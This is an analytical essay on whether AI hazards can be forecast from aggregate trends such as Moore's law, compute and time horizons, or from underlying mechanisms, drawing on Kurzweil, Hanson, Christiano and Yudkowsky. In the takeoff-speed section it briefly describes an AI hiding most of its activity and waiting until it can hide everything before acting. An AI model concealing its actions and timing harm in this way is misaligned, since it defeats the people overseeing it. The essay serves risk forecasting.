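# Forecasting the hazards of a changing technology from stable trends

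## Moore's law, aggregate trends and the step from a trend to a hazard

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the mid-1970s. It is the best-known case of a wider pattern, in which some summary measure of a technology grows at a steady rate for decades while engineers replace most of the techniques that produce the growth. Forecasters extend such trends to predict what a technology will be able to do. Some AI forecasters now also extend trends to predict when AI will become dangerous, which requires more assumptions.

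The law goes back to a graph in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a four-page magazine article by Gordon Moore, who then directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore argued that putting more components (transistors, resistors and the like) on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. At any given time, then, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. He estimated this number at about 50 in 1965 and found that it had roughly doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his line ran through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, but he extended it by ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975.

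The forecast came true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, worked out what had produced the growth. Since 1959 the component count had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four, though chips would keep getting larger and lines finer. So he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

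Moore was right about the new rate but partly wrong about the reason. In a history of the law, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) recounts that Moore expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to use up the remaining room for clever design by about 1980. Those memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, and component counts fell short of the forecast. Moore had found a real limit by examining what drove the trend, but he had based his argument on those memories, so the case doesn't clearly favor either extrapolating trends or understanding their causes.

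Later versions of Moore's law describe quantities other than component counts. The business press turned it into a claim that chip performance doubles every 18 months, but Moore told an interviewer in 1997, "I never said 18 months" (Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*). In 1965 he separately forecast that the cost of making a component would fall to a tenth by 1970. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) also plots transistor counts, computing speed, energy efficiency and the price of storage as separate series. These trends can diverge, as they did in the early 2000s, when clock speeds levelled off while component counts kept rising.

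Mollick argues that "Moore's law" is several laws that replaced one another under a single name, as the industry's attention moved from chips in general to memory chips and then to processors. The trend also looks smooth partly because Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could build. His 1975 graph has no points for 1965 to 1968, when few products came near that limit. The line would look much less regular if it included the ordinary chips of those years.

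### Growth rates, doubling times and straight lines

If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. This is why forecasters like logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Constant percentage growth, which curves ever more steeply upward on an ordinary scale, becomes a line that anyone can extend with a ruler.

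Two observations are enough to estimate the doubling time. If the quantity is N₁ at time t₁ and N₂ at time t₂, then

T = (t₂ − t₁) × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

In the 1997 interview Moore recalled extrapolating from about 60 components to about 64,000 over ten years. The ratio is 1,067 and its natural logarithm is 6.97, so the doubling time T is 10 × 0.693 / 6.97, or just under one year. Larger chips and finer lines alone had multiplied the count by 640 in 16 years, which by the same formula is a doubling every 1.7 years. That is close to the two years Moore forecast in his 1975 revision for when cleverness would no longer add to the count.

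Small differences in slope have large effects over long periods. In ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1,024, while one that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 32. A trend break is a lasting change in the slope or level of a trend, such as the one Moore announced in 1975.

Four more terms recur in the argument over such forecasts. An aggregate trend is a regular change over time in a summary measure of a technology, such as components per chip, whatever techniques produce it. A mechanism is the parts and causes that produce an outcome, described well enough to show what would change that outcome. Moore's breakdown of the growth in components per chip into chip area, line width and cleverness is a modest mechanism, since he could derive a change of slope from it. Technical churn is the replacement of one technique by another within a technology. Mollick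 counts at least 11 families of logic circuit in use in the years before 1979. Each in turn proved to have a flaw that ruled it out for more complex chips, while the component count kept rising. A paradigm shift is a change of the basic method, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors.

### The measures for AI

AI has also had a paradigm shift, in how developers train language models. Pretraining adjusts a model so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Until about 2024, developers relied mostly on pretraining. "Reasoning" models then appeared. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists what changed within a few months: heavier use of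 reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning before they reply.

Some measures of AI progress describe what goes into a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which Epoch AI estimates at about a factor of six a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so if a developer doubled its training compute in a year when algorithms became six times as efficient, its effective compute would grow twelvefold.

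Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining alone. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it as the model's average surprise over the whole text. The surprise is 1 bit when the model gave the correct next symbol a probability of one half and 2 bits when it gave it a quarter, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also report the loss as log-perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a set of OpenAI's own code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the figure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not their levels.

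Other measures describe what a finished model can do. Benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, are useful only for a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

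score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is this scale with more convenient numbers: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, comes out near 159. Only differences between scores mean anything. The index also squeezes many skills into one number, and Ho and colleagues found that this loses something. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

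Time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), so the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long, though it may need only minutes itself. METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every 7 months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. For models from 2024 on, the doubling time discussed in *METR Time Horizons* is about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon and the index move together fairly closely, as Ho and colleagues' capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But both measures need tasks hard enough to separate the best models, and METR staff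 report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### From a trend to a hazard

None of these quantities is a harm. What bears on harm is a risk-relevant property of a system, which may be a dangerous capability, a tendency to misbehave or a weakness in its safeguards. To get from a trend to a date for some danger, a forecaster needs a hazard threshold, the level of the measured quantity at which the danger becomes real. For a quantity that now stands at N, doubles every T months and has its hazard threshold at H, the waiting time is

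T × log₂(H/N)

Suppose the danger begins when a quantity reaches 16 times today's level. If the quantity doubles every 7 months, it will reach that threshold after four doublings, or 28 months. The wait falls to 14 months if either the doubling time is really 3.5 months or the threshold is only four times today's level. If a new technique changes how the danger depends on the quantity, the formula still gives a date, but there is no reason to expect the danger to arrive then.

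So a trend-based forecast of a hazard rests on three claims:

- the trend continues;
- the hazard threshold lies at a known level;
- the measured quantity still carries the danger after the technique has changed.

Any of them can fail while the other two hold, and the recent history of pretraining loss supplies an example of each.

The trend itself can break. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. A forecaster who knew in 2025 exactly which danger would appear at 0.76, and was right that loss would still be the measure to watch, would have missed the date by years. The philosopher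 Toby Ord worries that the change in slope is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Even if the same forecaster had predicted the whole loss curve, including the bend, they would still have needed a way to predict which capabilities would appear at each level of loss. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out when the figures were released that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.7, but that forecast doesn't specify what they will be. Skill at mathematics is not in itself a hazard, but a forecaster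 who wants to predict the loss at which a dangerous skill will appear has the same problem.

Even a correct curve and a correct threshold can stop being informative when the method changes. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the later model was far more capable. Kaplan notes that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a capability index (137 against 149). Someone who had learned the relationship between loss and capability from models trained by pretraining alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

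Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures the drift in 19 open-weight reasoning models. At constant pretraining loss, their ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. A hazard threshold set in units of loss would therefore go out of date even if loss followed its predicted curve exactly. It is uncertain how far the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, as Ivanov acknowledges, and it covers only capability, which is one of several properties that affect harm.

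Forecasters disagree mainly about whether to predict danger from aggregate trends or from the mechanisms beneath them, and about whether a trend that survives a change of technique is evidence about the dangerous properties of later systems. Some rely on the trend because they consider a regularity that has outlasted many techniques a safer guide than any theory of the next one. Others start from the mechanism because they think only knowledge of what produces a danger can show where it begins and whether a new technique will alter it. A third group trusts a trend only under stated conditions and wants to know in advance what would make them stop trusting it.

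## The case for forecasting from the trend

Forecasters often misjudge which technique will improve a technology, even when they are right about how fast it will improve. In 1975, Moore got the new doubling time right but the reason for it partly wrong. People who forecast from trends expect this. Overall progress has stayed predictable over periods when the contributions of individual techniques were not, so they extend the overall trend without predicting which techniques will sustain it.

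The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to forecast from the trend in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). His example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He foresaw the technique about as well as anyone could, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson thinks this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If so, someone who knows the key insight early still can't tell much about how fast the technology as a whole will advance.

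That supports the modest claim that past growth predicts the total better than a guess about the next technique does. The claim that the trend is enough to forecast a hazard is much stronger.

### Five generations of computing hardware

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for extrapolation. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines span five generations of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but growth continued through all five generations and sped up. Speed for the same money doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

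Kurzweil argues that each generation of a technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then flattening near a limit. As one method approaches its limit, engineers move to another. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and computing to keep growing regardless. On this view, signs that one technique is nearly exhausted are only weak evidence that overall growth will slow.

He also offered a simple model of why the total grows. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and they gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V, because they use today's machines to design the next ones. So

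dV/dt = kV, which gives V(t) = V₀ × e^(kt)

If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate g, then

dV/dt = k × e^(gt) × V, which gives V(t) = V₀ × exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The model works for any sequence of techniques, but only if each advance in knowledge stays as easy to find as the last.

An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the points. He calls the machines "famous", and in remarks published as *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) he describes putting them on the graph but gives no rule for choosing them. Machines often become famous because they were fast for their time, so the sample probably leans towards the best of each period, as Moore's did.

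This casts little doubt on the trend itself. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ between 1900 and 2000, and no choice of machines could create a rise that large. The acceleration is less certain, because swapping a few machines within a period could change that period's slope, and Kurzweil's dates depend on the acceleration. He put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that capacity around 2023. But his curve doubles every 2.1 years on average over the whole century, and extending it from 2000 at that steady rate moves the date to about 2048.

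### Bill Joy's hazard forecast

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by part of a Kurzweil book that he read before publication. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) used Moore's law to estimate when the danger might arrive. Until 1999 he had thought the law might hold only until about 2010, because he saw no technology that would clearly be ready to take over. Then a physicist told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy therefore extended the trend to 2030, when he wrote that machines would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That would be enough for the intelligent robots that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected.

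Growth by a factor of a million in 30 years takes 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. Moore disowned that version of his law. Doubling every two years gives a factor of about 33,000 over the same period.

Joy's experience fits the modest claim well. Chip makers kept raising transistor counts after 2010 using silicon. He would have done better to extend the trend from the start without asking what technology would come next, since his eventual reason for extending it was wrong.

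The danger in Joy's essay, however, comes from self-replication rather than from the trend line. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might make copies of itself. Joy added that building such things would take knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could do it. He used the computing trend to estimate when intelligent robots would arrive, but he couldn't use it to date an engineered plague, which he also feared, because a plague has no obvious threshold in computing power.

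### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) applies extrapolation to the whole world economy, using 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Hanson's preferred model has three growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The actual doubling time in 2000 was about 15 years, which he attributed to an unfinished transition to the industrial mode.

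Each mode was roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. If the next jump is about as large as one of those three, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

Hanson was therefore extrapolating from past trend breaks, which ordinary extrapolation misses. This method relies on a very small sample, and its answer changes with the model. When he added four exponential curves together, the next doubling time ranged from 0.05 to 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a note announcing an early version, gave one month to four years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, from 2008, he forecast a week to a month by shortening a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250, but that calculation gives about three weeks to three months.

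The dates are even less certain. Hanson refitted his models to data from before 1900 and compared their forecasts with actual twentieth-century growth. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. That model did predict the new doubling time almost exactly. Hanson concluded that timing estimates seem less reliable than estimates of growth rates, which makes it harder to forecast when a hazard will arrive. His sample dates for the next transition ran from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on what he assumed to be similar across modes.

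There may also have been no separate modes at all. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could have produced the same history. Hanson had tried the simplest curve of that kind, which fitted much worse than separate modes (an average error of 10%, against 1.7%) and reached infinity in 2004. Other accelerating curves might fit better.

Hanson and Joy both expected, based on rising computing power, machines that could match human minds. Joy feared human extinction, while Hanson argued in 2008 that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. The trend in computing power can't settle that disagreement, which is about what goals the machines would have and how they would live alongside humans.

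### Christiano's argument from continuity

An argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, could help connect trends to hazards. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have enormous effects. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a certain investment, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that could "merely radically transform" the world.

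In a debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described how AI would change the trend in a field's output (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). If humans produce x and AI produces y, with y growing faster, the total x + y stays close to the old trend while y is small. The slope changes when y catches up with x, and from then on people can measure how long AI takes to double its impact. Christiano guessed that each doubling would take about a year, rather than weeks.

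Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the pace of change matters because it affects how much warning people get. If change is gradual, developers can test weaker systems and governments can react before the most dangerous ones exist. Small harms might also show roughly where the threshold for large ones lies.

Yudkowsky accepted that there are always precursors but denied that their effects are proportionally smaller. His clearest example is a pair of nuclear reactors with almost identical designs. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows if it is 1.001 times as large. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so the harm might arrive all at once even if the capability rises smoothly.

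He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are much like human ones but which have far less than a tenth of our impact. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were still easy to make. AI companies, he argued, aim to make their systems useful and will take such gains as soon as they can. For the same reason, he expects faster jumps in fields where nobody has spent much money, such as Go before DeepMind put a large team on it.

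I find this convincing for abilities that companies compete to sell.

The case for forecasting from the trend is weaker for many properties that matter for risk, such as a tendency to deceive, which no company is trying to increase. Christiano notes in his own essay that features of human technology that "aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". He was also uncertain overall, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

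Gradual change can also be quick. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. A forecaster tracking that progress would get only a short warning.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Kurzweil, Hanson and Christiano all give some reason for the shape of their curves. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends extrapolating a trend even without an explanation for it. He criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees that they do, but points out that the slogan includes no date, and he lists forecasters who expected growth to flatten far too early.

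Alexander concedes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. For people who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. In his example, a geyser is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but quite likely to if it last erupted ten minutes ago. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years and puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

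To derive that figure, let A be the trend's age and T its total lifetime. If the present is a random moment in that lifetime, the fraction A/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years if T is less than 9, which means that A/T is greater than 7/9. The chance of that is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%

The chance that a trend that has lasted A years will last at least t more is A/(A + t). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule in 1993.

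Under Gott's rule, the trend's median remaining lifetime is seven years, but the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander uses both "on average" and "median", which lead to different forecasts. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) works out what follows if the mean remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the mean remaining lifetime equals the current age, the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to the square of that age, and the chance of the trend ending within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

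The start date matters at least as much. Alexander mentions starting in 2017 instead of 2019, and someone who treats METR's faster doubling of time horizons as a new trend would start in 2024.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years (median of A) | Same, if the mean is A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

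A forecaster who knows nothing about the mechanism has no principled way to choose between these rows, because the choice depends on which changes count as trend breaks.

The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the derivation itself. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that a random observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a process's lifetime, but shows that this yields no prediction once the observer knows its age. If S(T) is the chance that such a process lasts at least T years, judged before looking, then the chance that one of age A lasts t more years is

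S(A + t) / S(A)

This equals Gott's A/(A + t) only if S falls in proportion to 1/T, which means the process has no characteristic time scale. Caves gives a baseball example. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. If we assume only that they were as likely to win each year as any other club, the chance was 26%. AI progress does have characteristic time scales, such as how long it takes to build data centers. Alexander notes that forecasters who study these expect the current pace to be sustainable for another few years.

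People ask about AI when progress is striking or when they suspect that it is about to stop, not at random moments.

Gott's successful predictions are weak evidence for the rule because its 95% intervals are wide. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves points out that Gott predicted the musical *Cats* would run for between 100 days and 415 years more. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the interval is from about two months to 273 years more.

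Ignorance doesn't determine a single default forecast. Coefficient Giving's *could advanced ai drive explosive economic growth* also starts from distrust of detailed models, but it assigns some probability to explosive growth because growth has sped up greatly over history. Alexander's rule is still useful against someone who is sure that AI progress will stop soon and can't say why, because it puts the burden of explanation on them. But the 22% figure is too sensitive to its assumptions to use as a measured risk.

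### From duration to danger

Even if we knew exactly how long the trend would last, we still wouldn't know the time horizon at which AI becomes hazardous. Suppose that time horizons keep growing for exactly seven more years, starting from the 4 hours and 50 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5. If they double every 7 months, they grow 4,096-fold, to roughly ten years of full-time human work. If they double every 3.5 months, they reach about 40,000 years of work. Lindy's law doesn't help us determine whether an AI would need a horizon of a week, a year or a century to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid, for example.

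Kurzweil had a good answer to part of this problem. On an exponential curve, even a large error in the threshold moves the predicted date only a little. If his estimate of the brain's capacity was too low by a factor of 100, a yearly doubling would make up the difference in under seven years. A forecaster can therefore work with a very rough estimate of the threshold, as long as the danger depends on the quantity in the graph.

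Computing power alone fails that test, as Kurzweil recognized. He called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Developers instead trained neural networks on huge collections of text. A copied brain and a trained language model might need similar amounts of computing power and still behave very differently, so no one in 2001 could have predicted from the hardware trend which dangers to prepare for.

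## The case for forecasting from the mechanism

People who forecast from mechanisms start from this gap between hardware and behaviour. Danger depends on what a system does, and a growth curve is very little help in predicting that. A harmless example comes from the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold was an advance, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Someone who extrapolated accuracy scores might have predicted how accurate AlphaFold 2 would be, but to predict that biologists would rely on it, they also had to know how accurate a structure must be to be useful in a laboratory.

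How much skill an AI needs to shut down a power grid depends on how the operators defend the grid, and charts of AI progress don't show those defenses. On this view, forecasters have to study the mechanism to work out the hazard threshold and to judge whether a new technique will move it.

### Moravec's forecast

The usual example is a forecast from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. To estimate the computing power of a brain, he started with the retina, the part whose computations researchers understood best. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls comparing the retina's detection of edges and motion with similar steps in computer vision, which took about a billion operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. He then extended the falling cost of computing to estimate when machines that powerful would be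 available.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treats Moravec's forecast as a plain failure. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, Moravec projects a 10-trillion-operation supercomputer for about 2010 and infers that human-level AI will arrive at about the same time. By Yudkowsky's count, the hardware arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

Moravec's actual forecast was more careful. Christiano pointed out in a comment on the essay that the book dates the hardware to before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and to 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. Moravec cared more about the cheaper machines because he thought AI improves at the pace researchers get faster hardware, as he argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Kirkus Reviews quoted the book's prediction that robots with human intelligence would be common within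 50 years, and the Social Science Research Council's page on *Mind Children* gives 40 years for machines to equal humans. Those predictions point to a date between 2028 and 2038.

If anything, the hardware arrived early. Several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and Moravec notes that Virginia Tech reached that speed for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. So for years people could buy the computing power he had attributed to a brain, but nobody knew what program to run on it. That is enough to support Yudkowsky's argument, even if he blamed the wrong person.

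Moravec's own date may turn out to be accurate, but he expected a different route. He wanted engineers to work from the bottom up, adding senses and movement first, as evolution did. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999) he forecast robots with roughly the mind of a lizard by 2010 and of a human by 2040. Developers instead produced systems that write, program and do advanced mathematics, while robots with a person's manual skill are still rare. The two routes carry different dangers, and people preparing for lizard-like robots would not have worried about persuasive text or automated hacking.

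### Three factors, one graph

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power it takes to build such an AI at each level of knowledge. If C(t) is the available compute, K(t) the state of knowledge and R(K) the compute required, the date is the first t at which

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

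Forecasters had a good graph of C but no graph of K, and they didn't know the function R, so the imaginary Moravec uses the brain's 10 trillion operations in place of R.

The same hardware trend is consistent with very different waits for a hazardous capability. Suppose available compute doubles every 18 months and the capability requires about a million (2²⁰) times what is available now. If algorithms don't improve, the wait is 20 doublings, or 30 years. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every 18 months, the wait is 15 years. If algorithms don't improve and the true requirement is a thousand times higher than people thought, the wait is 45 years.

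The imaginary Moravec replies that even a thousandfold error in the compute requirement would move his date by only ten years, at the faster pace of hardware growth he assumes. This reply assumes that some definite amount of compute would be enough, but at some levels of knowledge, no amount may be. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results from one model by giving it far more computing power.

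A comparison of chess programs that Christiano commissioned, discussed in the comments under the essay, supports the same conclusion. Modern software could match Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. By that measure, hardware looks more important. If the target is the 2015 standard of play, software looks more important, because the old programs barely improve with more compute. Since the result depends on the target, an algorithm isn't worth a fixed multiple of computing power.

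Yudkowsky also compares computation to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation differently too, and that we take the comparison of computation seriously only because we know less about it. This goes too far. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labor spent on AI has grown by only a few, and that growth in hardware explains more of the field's progress. No one has found a similar relationship between wattage and progress in AI.

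Even with R unknown, the direction is clear, since available compute rises and the requirement falls as people learn more. Yudkowsky's joke about this is his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every 18 months. If that minimum is now I, and the cleverest person alive has an IQ of M, the world becomes destroyable in

1.5 × (I − M) years

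With M at 190, that is 15 years if I is 200, 90 years if I is 250, and 18 months if I is 191. Someone certain that the law was true would know that the problem gets worse every year, but not when it becomes urgent. The imaginary Moravec's reply doesn't help here, because the threshold enters the formula directly instead of through a logarithm.

Yudkowsky's practical advice is to adopt policies that work with at most two years of warning.

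### The Lucas critique

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the problem to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. The Phillips curve is a pattern in which low unemployment goes with high inflation, and it seemed to let governments reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But economists had observed the pattern while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. The country ended up with both high inflation and high unemployment.

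*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) restates the critique in terms of control engineering. Let x be the quantity that people track and u the action they take in response. If

x(t+1) = A × x(t) + B × u(t), where u(t) = F × x(t)

then

x(t+1) = (A + BF) × x(t)

An observer who records only x can measure the sum A + BF precisely but can't separate A from BF. If x grows by 40% a year, A could be 1 and BF 0.4, or A could be 1.2 and BF 0.2, and both would produce the same record of x. If people then double their response F, growth rises to 80% a year in the first case and 60% in the second.

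Yudkowsky thinks of Moore's law in this way, with the chip engineers in the role of F. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph ran straight on from the point where a $1,000 computer matches a brain to the point where it is a billion times as powerful. By then machines would be designing the chips. Suppose that human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and that the researchers then run on the computers they design. The next doubling takes 9 months and the one after it 4.5, so the total is

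18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

after which speed is infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the figure, only that faster engineers should bend the line upward. Kurzweil replied that machine intelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law on track.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* argues that Lucas overstated it, since researchers can sometimes separate A from BF by studying policy changes unrelated to the state of the economy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that old relations may also survive a small policy change because the public is slow to notice it. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports conflicting findings. Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for models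 of monetary policy, but Lindé had argued in 2001 that the standard test can't detect the problem in small samples.

*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) adds that technological breakthroughs, financial crises and changes in institutions can also break such relations. In AI, routine technical changes are probably like the small policy change that nobody reacts to, and a paradigm shift is more like the large one. Lindé's warning matters more for AI forecasters than for economists, because AI forecasters often have only a few years of data, and a trend that has held so far may not have faced a hard test yet.

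### Shapira's bomb

Liron Shapira, in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), used this kind of reasoning against Hanson, who had argued from his growth modes that the next economic transition would last about a decade, leaving time for ordinary testing to catch AI systems with the wrong goals. Shapira asks whether humans would go extinct if the United States accidentally dropped a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York.

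To answer the question, we would look at the energy released and at what happens to the world economy after it loses a region that Shapira puts at 300 miles wide. We wouldn't object that the explosion takes minutes while past economic transitions took years or longer, because those transitions are irrelevant to the question.

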